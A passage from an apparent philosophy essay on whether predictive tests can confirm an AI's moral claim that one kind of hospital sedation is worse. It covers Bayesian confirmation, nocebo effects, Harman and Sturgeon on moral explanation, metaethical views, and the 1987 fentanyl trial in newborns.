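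The hospital also has to prevent the AI or its developer from making twenty predictions and mentioning only the one that came true. It can do this by registering every prediction with an outsider beforehand and publishing every result. The entry for the sharp prediction should specify the number of patients, the date and wording of the interviews, the threshold of 17, and what will happen if some patients cannot be reached. Rubin notes that a vague plan reveals less, and cites a proposal that researchers should ideally register code that analyses the data automatically.

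Rubin also argues that registration loses its advantage if researchers may depart from the plan in response to the data. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold from 17 to 12 after the interviews, for a reason that sounds sensible. A reader of the register can see the change and work out that luck alone would reach 12 about 7.5% of the time, not 2%. But even 7.5% is too low, because the hospital might have made some other sensible-sounding change if the results had been different, and nobody knows how many such changes it would have accepted. Rubin concludes that such a plan is no more transparent than an unregistered one. That seems a little harsh, since without a register the reader would not know about the change.

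### Predictions that cause their own success

A patient who hears that K often leads to nightmares may lie awake expecting one. Drug warnings can have a similar effect, which doctors call the nocebo effect. *Translating knowledge on placebo and nocebo effects into clinical practice* describes a study of finasteride in which 43.6% of men told about possible sexual side effects reported them, compared with 15.3% of those not told. For atenolol, a heart drug, the figures were 31% and 16%. In an angina trial described in *The Nocebo Effect*, consent forms that mentioned stomach problems were associated with a sixfold larger increase in both stomach symptoms and the number of patients who chose to stop treatment.

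An effect this large is enough to ruin the hospital's test. Suppose staff warn the 200 K patients about nightmares but not the 200 L patients, and the warning has the same effect as the one about atenolol. Then, on average, 62 K patients and 32 L patients would report nightmares even if K and L were alike. The difference would reach the threshold of 17 about 95% of the time. If the prediction has a probability of 0.99 when the claim is true and 0.95 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.04, so a confirmed prediction should barely raise the doctor's probability for the claim above 0.10.

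Nocebo effects are not always this strong. Holzhüter and Hamann (2020), in *Nocebo effects by providing informed consent in shared decision making?*, gave 51 psychiatric patients with sleeping problems a pill they were told was inactive, and found no significant difference between those who received detailed information about side effects and those who received little. A trial that small could easily miss a moderate effect. The review *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* found mixed results for side effects, with warnings mostly changing how many symptoms patients reported or blamed on the treatment, rather than their physical condition. Warnings could still distort a hospital's test if it depends on what patients report.

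To prevent this, the hospital should keep the labels from the patients. It may still have a duty to warn them, but it can give everyone the same warning, so that K patients don't expect bad dreams more than L patients do. The nurses who conduct the interviews shouldn't know the labels either, because a nurse who expects nightmares may ask about them more persistently, much as Blondlot's colleagues saw brighter sparks. The AI also shouldn't have any role in the patients' later care. If it could recommend a different sleeping pill for K patients, it might bring about the outcome it predicted even if the patients and nurses didn't know the labels.

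### What a failed prediction does

If the sharp prediction fails, the same rule applies to the failure. A true claim had a probability of 0.1 of failing and a false one had a probability of 0.98, so

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.1}{0.98} \approx 0.0113,$$

and the doctor goes from 0.10 to about 0.011. If the vague prediction fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, and the doctor ends at 1/64, or about 0.016. The two failures are almost equally damaging, although the successes were very different, because in both cases a true claim would have failed only one time in ten. An AI that wants to avoid this can say that its prediction was never very probable. But then a success would have counted for less too, which is why it should state its probabilities in advance.

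A single failure need not cancel an earlier success. If one sharp prediction succeeds and a second, independent one fails, the doctor's probability ends at about 0.34, well above the initial 0.10. Someone who heard only about the success would assign 0.83.

The AI can also blame an auxiliary assumption, such as that patients answer honestly. Let this assumption have a probability of 0.9, whether or not the reality claim is true. If the claim is true, suppose the prediction always succeeds with honest patients and always fails with dishonest ones, which gives the overall figure of 0.9 used above. If the claim is false, the prediction fails 98% of the time either way. There are then two ways to get a failure:

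- The claim is true and the patients are not honest. This has a probability of 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01.
- The claim is false and luck does not rescue the prediction. This has a probability of 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882.

The probability that the claim is true is therefore 0.01/0.892, or about 0.011, as before. The AI's excuse has not improved its position, because the calculation already allowed for embarrassed patients. The assumption of honesty is almost unharmed and goes from 0.90 to 0.89. But people who begin with more confidence in the claim will distribute the blame differently:

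| Probability of the claim before the failure | Probability of the claim afterwards | Probability that patients are honest, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.90, then 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.90, then 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.90, then 0.08 |

The bottom row resembles the case of Uranus, where astronomers were so confident in Newton's theory that it was reasonable to doubt the number of planets instead. Gershman (2019) remarks that the discovery of Neptune shows such resistance to evidence can be productive, though psychologists usually treat it as a flaw in human reasoning. The bottom row may also describe the AI. If the AI is 99% sure that K is real, it can sincerely conclude that the patients are embarrassed, while a doctor who started with a probability of 0.10 should conclude from the same interviews that the AI is almost certainly wrong. The doctors therefore shouldn't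 let the AI decide which premise was false.

Mayo argues that a method that assigns blame according to what each person already believed does not solve the problem. *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* argues that scientists often do find the faulty premise by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. The hospital could record the sleep of some K patients and compare the recordings with their answers. If this raised the probability of honesty to 99% before the main test, even someone who was 99% sure of the claim would drop to about 50% when the prediction failed. A Bayesian can also welcome separate tests, because their results change the probabilities that go into the calculation.

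An excuse that nobody can test separately is much less respectable. Worrall gives the example of Immanuel Velikovsky, who believed that a huge comet had nearly struck the earth in biblical times and caused the disasters described in the Old Testament. When it turned out that several other literate cultures had recorded no such disasters, Velikovsky said they had suffered from "collective amnesia". His only evidence that a culture had amnesia was that it had no records of the disasters. The AI would be doing the same if its only evidence that certain patients were embarrassed was that they had reported no nightmares.

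Repeating the test may not expose such an excuse. If three sharp predictions fail and each depends on a different auxiliary assumption, the doctors' probability for the claim falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 8,500. But if all three depend on patients answering honestly, embarrassment could explain every failure, so the probability falls to about 1 in 100 after the first failure and stays there however often the nurses ask. The doctors would learn more from a measurement that doesn't depend on what patients are willing to say.

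## Whether the support reaches the moral claim

When luck is the only other explanation, a sharp prediction that comes true raises a doctor's probability for the reality claim from 0.10 to 0.83. The importance claim needs a separate calculation, because the difference between K and L could be real without mattering. Suppose the doctor gives the difference a 0.2 chance of mattering morally if it is real. The importance claim then has a probability of 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 before any test.

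### A ceiling of 0.2

The sharp prediction is now about something nobody minds, such as a slightly raised level of a harmless hormone the next morning, to keep the badness of nightmares out of the calculation for now. As before, its probability is 0.9 if the reality claim is true and 0.02 if it is false.

In a hypothetical set of a thousand claims like the AI's, the difference is real in 100, and in 20 of those it also matters. Ninety of the 100 pass the test, 18 where the difference matters and 72 where it doesn't. Another 18 claims pass by luck, although there is no difference. So 108 claims pass, and the difference matters in 18 of them, or about 17%.

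The probability of the importance claim is now more than eight times as high, but only because the reality claim has become more probable. Among the real differences, one in five mattered before the test and one in five matter after it. If $R$ is the reality claim, $M$ says that the difference matters, and $E$ is the result, then

$$P(R \wedge M \mid E) = P(R \mid E) \times P(M \mid R \wedge E) \approx 0.83 \times 0.2 \approx 0.17.$$

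The second factor stays at 0.2 because the hormone is just as likely to rise whether or not a real difference matters:

$$P(E \mid R \wedge M) = P(E \mid R \wedge \neg M).$$

Philosophers say that $R$ screens off $E$ from $M$. Once the doctor supposes that the difference is real, supposing that it also matters does not change how probable the hormone reading is. Further readings of this sort could raise the probability of the reality claim to 0.99 or 0.9999, but the probability of the importance claim would approach 0.2 and never exceed it. If the doctor had begun with 0.02 or 0.7 instead of 0.2, that number would be the limit.

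The result can change what the hospital should do all the same. The 0.2 covers both the chance that K is the worse kind and the chance that L is. Suppose the doctor gives the AI's warning a little weight and divides the 0.2 into 0.15 for K and 0.05 for L. Switching to L is worthwhile when $(p - q)h > c$, and the success raises $p - q$ from 0.01 to about 0.083. If L costs a twentieth as much as the harm it might prevent, switching was a bad bargain before the test and is a good one now, although nobody has learned anything about morality. (If the doctor had no idea which kind was worse, $p$ and $q$ would be equal before and after, and the hospital would have no reason to switch.)

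### Tacking a moral claim onto a factual one

Philosophers of science call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. It first arose for the simple view that evidence supports a theory whenever the theory, together with background assumptions, implies the evidence. If Newton's theory implies that Venus will appear in a certain place tonight, so does Newton's theory plus the claim that eating eggs is wrong. On the simple view, seeing Venus there supports the combination of the two.

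Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, call an added claim irrelevant when it doesn't change how probable the original theory makes the evidence, which is the screening-off condition above. They prove that the theory and the added claim together still gain probability, but less than the theory alone. The combined gain is the theory's gain multiplied by the probability of the added claim, given the theory. Here the reality claim gained about 0.73 and the importance claim about 0.15, a fifth as much.

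Support for the importance claim can look stronger when it is measured by the likelihood ratio, but that support comes entirely from the reality claim. The likelihood ratio is 45 for the reality claim and 9.8 for the importance claim. If we take the difference to be real, the likelihood ratio for whether it matters is 1. The hospital could truthfully report that the result was almost ten times as probable if the importance claim is true as if it is false, and many readers would mistakenly conclude that the test had provided evidence about right and wrong.

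In *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* (2004), Maher thinks there is no paradox to solve. If someone tosses a fair coin twice, the probability of two heads is 1/4. Once the first toss lands heads, it rises to 1/2, although the first toss has no influence on the second. For Maher, evidence for one part of a package does make the whole package more probable, and the intuition that it can't is wrong. In *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013), however, Mayo agrees with the philosopher Clark Glymour that Fitelson's answer "scarcely solves the real problem".

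Maher and Mayo both seem to be right about the hospital's case. The doctor should raise the probability of the importance claim to 0.17, as Maher's coin example suggests. But by Mayo's standard the claim has not passed a severe test, because it would have passed just as easily if the difference were real but morally unimportant.

### Effects that are bad in themselves

To raise the 0.2, the doctors need evidence that is more probable if a real difference matters than if it doesn't. Nightmares can provide this, given the bridge premise that needless suffering is bad. To keep the figures simple, suppose that a difference between K and L would matter only if K caused nightmares. A real difference that matters then passes the nightmare test with probability 0.9, while one that doesn't matter passes only by luck, with probability 0.02:

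| A thousand claims like the AI's | Before any test | Pass the hormone test | Pass the nightmare test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The difference is real and matters | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| The difference is real but does not matter | 80 | 72 | 1.6 |
| There is no difference | 900 | 18 | 18 |
| Share in which the difference matters | 2% | 17% | 48% |

The nightmare test supports the reality claim less, leaving it at 0.52 instead of 0.83, because most real differences now fail too. But it raises the importance claim well above the previous upper limit, because about 92% of the real differences that pass matter.

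This improvement depends entirely on the bridge premise, because no purely factual statement implies a moral one. Philosophers call this principle the is–ought gap and often trace it to David Hume, who noticed that writers on morality slide from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. For example, "K causes nightmares" does not imply "the hospital ought to avoid K" without the added premise that suffering is bad, and the nightmares are not evidence for that premise.

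The is–ought gap, however, concerns strict implication, and most evidence doesn't imply what it supports. Wet streets are evidence that it has rained, but they don't imply it, since someone may have washed them. So the gap doesn't establish that facts can never be evidence for a moral claim.

Physicists detect a proton by the trail it causes. Viggiano points out that suffering is a different kind of evidence, because it makes an act wrong rather than being caused by the act's wrongness. People can therefore use suffering as evidence only if they already agree that it counts. If one person condemns the torture of cats because of the cats' pain, and another thinks that only human pain matters, they have nothing to check. Similarly, two doctors can use the nightmares to settle their dispute about K only because they already agree that nightmares count.

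In the second version of the example, the doctors could look for signs of pain during the operation, as doctors did with newborn babies, who cannot describe what they feel. But K might not involve pain or anything else people already care about. The AI could then propose a new bridge premise, such as "operations with feature F are bad", but F would be as obscure to the doctors as K.

### The proton and the burning cat

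The ceiling could also fail if wrongness itself had effects, because the nurses might then record one of them. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that we have no reason to believe wrongness has any effects. In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of Harman's book *The Nature of Morality*, a physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave trails of vapour, and thinks, "There goes a proton." To explain this thought, we can reasonably assume that a proton passed through the chamber and caused the trail.

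Suppose you turn a corner, see children set fire to a cat, and immediately think this is wrong. To explain that thought, we should assume that the children really are burning a cat and that you have certain moral feelings, perhaps from your upbringing. We don't seem to need to assume also that the act really is wrong. So your reaction is evidence only about "you and your moral sensibility".

Harman considers children who burn the cat precisely because it is wrong. Even then, their belief that it is wrong explains their behaviour, and they could have had that belief even if it were false. Nobody can see the number 12, but observations support mathematics indirectly because physicists need it to explain what they observe, whereas they never seem to need ethics for this.

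The AI's verdict on K can be treated the same way. If the AI consistently labels the same operations K under careful conditions, the best explanation is that the recordings of those operations differ in some way from the others. But its training may be enough to explain why it adds that K is wrong.

Harman grants that people can test moral principles against their feelings about imagined cases. Most people think a doctor should save five accident victims rather than one. But they are horrified by the idea of cutting up a healthy patient for organs that would save five others, so they reject the principle that one should always save the greater number. The doctors can't test K this way because they have no such feelings about it.

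Harvard's *The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022) restates Harman's reasoning roughly as follows:

1. A non-moral fact is evidence for a moral fact only if it implies the moral fact, or if the moral fact is part of the best explanation of it.
2. The best explanation of a non-moral fact never includes a moral one.
3. No non-moral fact implies a moral fact. (This is the is–ought gap.)
4. So we can have no evidence for any moral fact.
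5. So there are no moral facts.

The last step seems too quick, because something may exist even if we have no evidence for it. Harman did not accept the conclusion either. According to *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (Cline, 2015), he thought that moral facts are identical to certain less puzzling facts that do explain things. He also noted that facts about the average American never explain anything we observe about a particular American, yet we have plenty of evidence for them. Similarly, a moral fact might sum up many facts for which we have evidence.

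### Sturgeon's reply

Sturgeon, whose utilitarian example came up earlier, rejected the second premise. If a moral fact were completely irrelevant to an event, the event would have happened even if the moral fact had been different. He gave two cases in which it would not have. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the murder of millions of Jews. If the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would not have been burning a cat, and the onlooker would not have condemned them.

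Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) details a third example. Slavery was very old and existed throughout the New World, but vigorous and fairly widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and French- and English-speaking North America. Part of Sturgeon's explanation is that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier slavery in Latin America.

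All three examples rely on the principle that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference, which philosophers call supervenience. We can't imagine exactly the same cruelty to the cat without its wrongness, so we have to imagine the children doing something else, such as stroking the cat. We can then use observation to test whether someone's judgment depends on the moral facts. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a person who hates children and condemns whatever they do. That person would have condemned them for stroking the cat too, so the wrongness of burning it does not explain the person's judgment.

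Harman may instead have been asking whether the onlooker would still have condemned the same cruel act if such acts were not wrong. Sturgeon admits that the onlooker would, but thinks the physicist is in the same position. If our physics were badly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, a physicist who believed the theory would still "see" a proton. Nobody rejects physics for this reason. We rely on our best physical theory when we decide what explains what, and Sturgeon thinks we may rely on our moral beliefs in the same way.

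That is a good defence of our judgment about the cat, but it doesn't help with K. Almost everyone already believes that it is wrong to burn cats for fun. The only belief about K is the AI's, which the doctors want to test. A doctor who thinks K is wrong can say that if K operations had not been wrong, they would have been physically different, and so the hormone readings would have been different. A colleague who thinks L is wrong can say the same about L. Both views pass Sturgeon's test, so the test gives the hospital no reason to prefer one to the other.

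Other critics deny that moral facts explain even the familiar cases. Cline collects several of their objections. Brian Leiter thinks our belief that someone is honest explains our trust at least as well as their honesty does, and that citing Hitler's depravity only restates what we wanted to explain. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that rudeness has no effects of its own, because the physical and psychological facts that make a remark rude cause everything we attribute to its rudeness. Alexander Miller claims that someone with unlimited knowledge could explain everything without mentioning moral properties.

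Sturgeon's defenders answer that the same reasoning would get rid of thoughts and DNA, because someone with unlimited knowledge of physics wouldn't need to mention those either. *Moral realism and program explanation* (2007) defends moral explanations against Miller with Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's idea that a property can explain an event by ensuring that some suitable cause is present. For example, the heat of the water explains why a sealed flask cracked, even though a particular group of molecules broke the glass. This seems a fair answer to Thomson and Miller. It is hard to believe that oppression had nothing to do with the protests in apartheid South Africa, even if someone could describe every event there in terms of particles.

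Cline accepts that oppression causes protest and that kindness encourages friendship, but objects that these may not be moral explanations. Words like "oppressive" and "kind" describe a lot as well as blaming or praising. The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen has argued that the blame and praise are not part of what these words mean, and that speakers convey them through their shared values. If so, the explanations that Sturgeon's side relies on most are descriptive, leaving only much less convincing ones that use bare words like "wrong". Cline concedes that Väyrynen's account is controversial. But K is a difficult case for Sturgeon's side even if the account is mistaken. If the AI could truthfully call K cruel or humiliating, people would at least partly understand what was wrong with it. An AI that can only call K "wrong" can't give the kind of moral explanation that works best.

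Viggiano draws a more useful point from the Hitler example, that we can sometimes detect a moral fact by its effects, much as we detect a proton. People infer that Hitler was depraved from his deeds, which were effects of his depravity. This inference relies on a belief about how depraved people behave. The doctors have no such belief about what wrongful sedation does to hormones, but they may have one about how people react when they discover that somebody has wronged them.

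### Asking people who know both kinds

Suppose the AI's prediction about the volunteers who remember both kinds of sedation comes true, and most of them say the hospital ought to avoid K.

Harman's argument suggests the obvious objection that the volunteers' answers reveal only their psychology. An AI that understood people well could predict their moral opinions without knowing anything about right and wrong. In the eighteenth century, it might have correctly predicted that most gentlemen would defend duelling, but that wouldn't have shown that duelling was right.

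Ideal observer theorists hold that "K is wrong" means roughly that an ideal observer would disapprove of K. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine them all vividly, is impartial, calm and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth doesn't require the observer to know the moral facts, because that would make the definition circular. If this theory is right, the reactions of suitable observers are what we need to study, and the fact that they are psychological is no objection. The gentlemen's reactions were poor evidence about duelling because the gentlemen were neither impartial nor calm about their honour.

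The volunteers' verdict can therefore count for very different amounts. The middle row of this table is for someone who thinks that informed people are a fallible guide to moral facts that don't depend on anyone's reactions:

| What the doctor thinks of the volunteers' verdict | Probability that they condemn K if the difference is real and K is wrong | Probability that they condemn K if the difference is real but does not matter | Chance that K is wrong, if the difference is real (initially 0.2) |
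|---|---|---|---|
| It reveals only their psychology | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| It is a fallible guide to the moral facts | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| It is close to an ideal observer's verdict | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

(The table leaves out the possibility that L is the worse kind.) A doctor who finds all three views equally plausible should end at 0.40, twice the old ceiling. So the hospital can learn something from the volunteers without first settling what morality is.

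The bottom row is optimistic, though. The volunteers know what both kinds of sedation felt like, but an ideal observer would also know what K is. If K is beyond human understanding, it is unclear whether anyone could know that and still be "otherwise normal". Comparing memories of the two sedations may also not reveal what is wrong with K, because it may not be part of the patient's experience.

### What different theories of morality imply

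In the first version of the example, the doctors don't need a theory of what moral claims are to treat nightmares as a reason to avoid K, because nearly everyone opposes needless suffering. In the second version, different theories of moral claims lead to different conclusions about the hospital's tests.

Naturalists believe that moral facts belong to the natural world that science studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* mentions that they may be extremely complex empirical facts, which people might keep disagreeing about for the same reason they disagree about difficult scientific questions. This view is the most favourable for the AI, because a machine that can detect a patient's sex in a photograph of the eye might also detect a complex moral fact before people do. Naturalists can draw a comparison with pain, which can be a different physical state in different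 animals. K might likewise be an unfamiliar form of a familiar wrong. If so, its effects should resemble those of the familiar forms, and finding such effects would raise the 0.2.

A naturalist still needs a reason to think K is a form of wrong rather than something with effects similar to those of wrongs. For example, an insult and a hard but worthwhile day's work might both raise the same stress hormone. Naturalists can try to supply this reason with a general theory of what makes acts wrong, but they would have to establish that theory from cases people understand.

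Non-naturalists think moral facts are not the kind science studies, and most doubt that these facts cause anything. They can accept Harman's contrast between protons and cats, because they never thought people discover that cruelty is wrong through the effects of its wrongness. Jane knows that 7 + 5 = 12, though nobody thinks that fact causes her to believe it. Most of us are also far surer that torturing a child for fun is wrong than of any theory about what counts as evidence. So for a non-naturalist, the hormone test can support the reality claim, but the doctors have to settle the importance claim by moral argument.

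Even a non-naturalist can count observations as evidence for moral claims, however. McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, denies that a fact must explain the evidence for it. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but the storm doesn't explain the barometer's fall, since low pressure explains both. McGrath concludes that observations can confirm moral claims even if moral facts have no effects. Majors goes further in *Moral Explanation* and argues that non-naturalists should remain open to the idea that moral properties do have effects.

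But if moral facts have no effects, it is hard to see why anyone's moral beliefs would match them. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane distinguishes justifying our moral beliefs from explaining why they are reliable, and thinks philosophers have confused the two when discussing Harman. A person might be able to justify their moral beliefs without explaining why they are reliable. But the hospital has no independent justification for believing that K is wrong, so it would need some reason to expect training to have made the AI's moral beliefs reliable.

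Expressivists hold that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, instead of describing a moral fact. Harman remarks that on a view like this, expecting moral judgments to explain observations is like expecting "Alas!" or "Close the door!" to explain them. Much of the view's appeal comes from an argument of Hume's. Anyone who sincerely judges that something is wrong feels some motivation to avoid it, but a belief about the facts never motivates anyone unless they also want something, so a moral judgment is not a belief about the facts. The example of K fits this argument well, because a doctor could accept everything the AI says about hormones and brain waves and still not care, and another correct prediction would only give the doctor one more belief.

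For an expressivist, people can learn from the tests what they would be approving or disapproving of, and then have to decide what they care about. Expressivists can still use ordinary moral talk. Sinclair (2012), in *Expressivist Explanations*, argues that they can agree that a man called Brian thrived because his parents treated him with decency, even if nobody in the family thought of it as decency. They can also accept that some of our judgments would have been different if the acts had not been wrong. If Sinclair is right, we can't use Sturgeon's examples to decide between expressivism and realism, the view that there are moral facts for our judgments to describe. Many expressivists also say that "it is true that K is wrong" adds nothing to "K is wrong", so they can call moral judgments true.

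It is less clear how an expressivist should interpret the 0.2. Perhaps it is the doctor's estimate of how likely they would be to oppose K after learning more and thinking it over. That would make the volunteers' answers relevant again, as a guide to the doctor's own. But someone who cannot conceive of K can hardly oppose K itself, only whatever the AI condemns.

A more extreme position is that nothing is right or wrong, so the 0.2 should be 0 and no prediction can raise it. Harman points out that this implies slavery was not unjust, which is very hard to believe, but also that people once found it hard to believe the earth was round. Someone who takes this position must also give up the objection to nightmares, so the position counts against the first version of the hospital's argument as much as the second.

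### A moral difference that leaves no trace

Suppose two patients have the same operation. One signed the consent form, and a clerk forged the other's signature. The clerk dies, a fire destroys the files, and neither patient ever suspects anything. The two operations differ morally, but nothing anyone can observe afterwards would distinguish them. Non-naturalists can easily accept this. So can naturalists, because the forgery was an ordinary event that people can no longer detect.

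A moral distinction can therefore be true without having any visible consequence, so failing to derive a prediction from it doesn't refute it. The fact that patients' lives go well is evidence against the importance claim only if the AI said that K makes them go worse. The screening off that prevents a successful hormone prediction from raising the 0.2 chance that a real difference would matter also prevents a failed one from lowering it. If the sharp prediction fails, the probability of the reality claim falls to about 0.011 and that of the importance claim to about 0.002, but the chance that a real difference would matter stays at 0.2.

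The claim that L is the kind to avoid is just as hard to refute, and so is the claim that surgeons should never operate on odd-numbered dates. If the doctors know only that nothing has refuted the AI's warning, they have no reason to make $p$ higher than $q$, and the hospital should not pay for the switch. To justify paying, they would need a moral argument they can follow or some reason to trust the AI's moral judgment.

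## Two medical disputes in which effects were taken to support moral claims

In two medical disputes, doctors drew moral conclusions from effects that anyone could observe. In the 1980s, researchers measured the effects of surgery on newborns, and many doctors concluded that babies should have proper anaesthesia. In 1851, a Southern physician concluded from the fact that some enslaved people ran away that they had a disease and that their masters ought to keep them submissive. Someone who didn't know how these disputes would end could still have distinguished the two cases, but would have had to consider more than the quality of the evidence.

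### Surgery on newborns without pain relief

Until the late 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns who had received little or nothing for pain. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) cites a report on operations to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that should close by itself after birth. In 77% of cases, the babies had only a drug that paralyses the muscles, or that drug with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, a combination known as the "Liverpool technique". *Pain in the Neonate* (Tyler, 1988) notes that about half of adults given this combination can later recall conversations or other events during surgery. A paralysed baby cannot cry or pull away, or say afterwards whether it hurt.

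Anand and Hickey (1988) review several reasons doctors gave for this practice in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*. Early studies had concluded that newborns react to painful stimuli without using the cortex, the part of the brain that adults need for conscious perception. Newborns' nerves also lack much of their myelin, a fatty coating that speeds up signals. Anand and Hickey answer that adults' pain signals also travel along fibres with little or no myelin. Missing myelin only slows a signal, and signals have a shorter distance to travel in a baby.

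Another reason was that babies would not remember the pain. This could be a factual claim, that a baby without memories cannot interpret a sensation as pain, or a moral one, that forgotten pain is unimportant. Anand and Hickey reply with evidence of lasting effects. In one randomised study, 90% of babies behaved differently for more than 22 hours after circumcision, compared with 16% of uncircumcised babies. In a similar study, babies who had a local anaesthetic did not show these changes. But a doctor who thinks only remembered pain matters could accept this evidence and still consider a day of irritability trivial, and someone who thinks pain is bad while it lasts doesn't need the evidence about memory.

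Doctors also feared that stronger drugs would harm such small patients. Tyler mentions that halothane, a more powerful anaesthetic, weakens newborns' hearts more than adults'. Fear of harm may have mattered more than any theory about pain. *Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain* (1988) reports a survey completed by 60 of the 66 members of the British and Irish specialists' association. Most believed that even newborns feel pain, yet they were reluctant to prescribe pain relief.

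### The 1987 trial

Anand's doctoral thesis, *Metabolic and endocrine effects of surgery and anaesthesia in the human newborn infant* (1985), began with 29 newborns. Their bodies reacted strongly to surgery, and the reaction differed with the anaesthetic used. The difference could have been a coincidence, or doctors might have chosen different drugs for sicker babies. Anand therefore designed randomised trials to test the anaesthetic's effect on new patients.

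*Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green, 1987) reports the best-known trial. All sixteen premature babies had surgery on the ductus arteriosus and received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid, at 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight.

The babies without fentanyl had significantly larger changes in adrenaline, noradrenaline and several other hormones, and in blood sugar and lactate. On the second and third days after surgery, their urine contained more of a substance that the body releases when it breaks down muscle protein. They also had circulatory and metabolic complications, and Yuki and colleagues add that they needed more help from a ventilator. The trial paper concluded only that preventing the stress response "may be associated with an improved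 postoperative outcome".

This was a fairly severe test of the claim that fentanyl reduces the stress response. If newborns' nervous systems had been too immature to react to an operation, the two groups should have had similar hormone levels. An adult who is warned about symptoms might report more of them, but expectation could not have raised the babies' adrenaline.

The evidence about complications was weaker because the groups were small. If five of the sixteen babies had a complication and fentanyl made no difference, at least four of the five would be in the group without fentanyl about 14% of the time by chance. Other trials made chance a less likely explanation. Yuki and colleagues describe one in which 36 newborns had nitrous oxide with or without halothane. The babies without halothane had more complications, including stomach bleeding and irregular heartbeats. In another, newborns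 given deeper anaesthesia for heart surgery had fewer infections and deaths than those given lighter anaesthesia.

### Whether the babies felt it

The trial can support a moral conclusion in two ways. One argument goes through pain:

1. Without fentanyl, the babies had a larger stress response. (The trial showed this.)
2. They felt the operation as pain. (The trial left this open.)
3. A baby's pain is bad. (Nearly everyone already accepted this.)
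4. So doctors have a reason to give fentanyl.

The other does not mention pain:

1. Without fentanyl, the babies had more complications. (The trial gave some evidence for this.)
2. Complications are bad for a baby. (Everyone already accepted this.)
3. So doctors have a reason to give fentanyl.

Each argument relies on a bridge premise, which the trial did not test.

The pain argument is incomplete because a body can produce stress hormones without feeling anything. Nerves carry signals from a wound to the parts of the brain that control these hormones, and blood loss or a change in temperature can set off the same response. Fentanyl should reduce the hormones whether or not the baby was conscious of the wound. Suppose a doctor thought it equally likely that these babies did or did not feel pain. If the trial's result had a probability of 0.95 if they did and 0.8 if they did not, the doctor's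 probability that they felt pain should rise only from 0.50 to 0.54. These figures are invented, but the two probabilities of the result should be fairly close. Yuki and colleagues call the result "consistent with the concept that neonates could feel pain", but it is also consistent with neonates feeling no pain.

Anand and Hickey acknowledged that none of their evidence could show whether a newborn experiences pain as an older child does. Some of it bears on the question more directly than hormones do, since trained listeners can distinguish a baby's cry of pain from a cry of hunger, and parts of a newborn's cortex are already active. Reading these as signs of pain depends on the auxiliary assumption that babies are enough like adults for the same signs to mean the same thing. Forty years later, that assumption is still hard to check. In Scientific American's *The Mystery of How Babies Experience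 Pain*, a researcher explains that babies close to full term often show a brainwave specific to pain, much like an adult's. Premature babies, like those in the trial, tend to show bursts of activity that a tap can also produce. The researcher warns that even the clearer signal does not directly show what a baby feels.

Still, doctors did not have to settle this before deciding what to do. As with the choice between K and L, they could weigh the probability $p$ that a baby feels pain without the stronger drug, and the badness $h$ of that pain, against the drug's cost $c$, including its risks. Nobody thought that fentanyl would cause more pain, so giving it is worthwhile when

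$$p\,h > c.$$

A doctor who believed that strong anaesthetics might kill a premature baby would put $c$ very high, and could refuse the drug even while thinking that babies probably feel pain. *Fentanyl-air-oxygen anesthesia for ligation of patent ductus arteriosus in preterm infants* (1981) had already provided some evidence against this belief. It describes ten premature babies who received three to five times the dose used in the later trial. Their circulation remained stable, and they woke within an hour. In the later trial, babies who had fentanyl appeared to recover better. If they did, $c$ was negative and fentanyl was worth giving even if $p$ was 0. The trial could therefore change what doctors ought to do while providing very little evidence about whether babies feel pain.

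This only works where the drug improves health. *Fentanyl Exposure Is Associated with Adverse Respiratory Outcomes in Ventilated Preterm Neonates* is about premature babies who receive fentanyl because they are on a ventilator rather than for an operation. It cites a review of 23 trials which concluded that opioids probably have little or no effect on deaths or time spent on the ventilator. In one large trial, fentanyl lowered pain scores during short procedures, but more of the babies who received it were still on a ventilator after a week. Here $c$ may well be positive, so doctors have to consider how likely these babies are to feel pain.

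### Criticism and the change in practice

According to Tyler, some doctors wrote to *The Lancet*, which had published the trial, to object that it was unfair to the babies who did not get fentanyl because their anaesthesia was inadequate. Anand and colleagues replied that it was a well-accepted technique. The critics had a point about what the trial could show, since it compared fentanyl with something weak and did not establish how much anaesthesia a baby needs. (Yuki and colleagues cite a later study of 40 children having heart surgery, in which 25–50 micrograms of fentanyl per kilogram was enough to suppress the stress response.) But the critics did not dispute the moral claim, because their complaint assumed that babies ought to have adequate anaesthesia.

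The public reaction was fiercer. A parliamentary investigation began in Britain after allegations that the researchers were experimenting on helpless infants. In the Bernard Becker Medical Library's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History* (2019), Anand recalls that colleagues were lukewarm about the work at first. Newspapers then ran stories about disgraceful doctors who operated on babies without anaesthesia, and later printed apologies.

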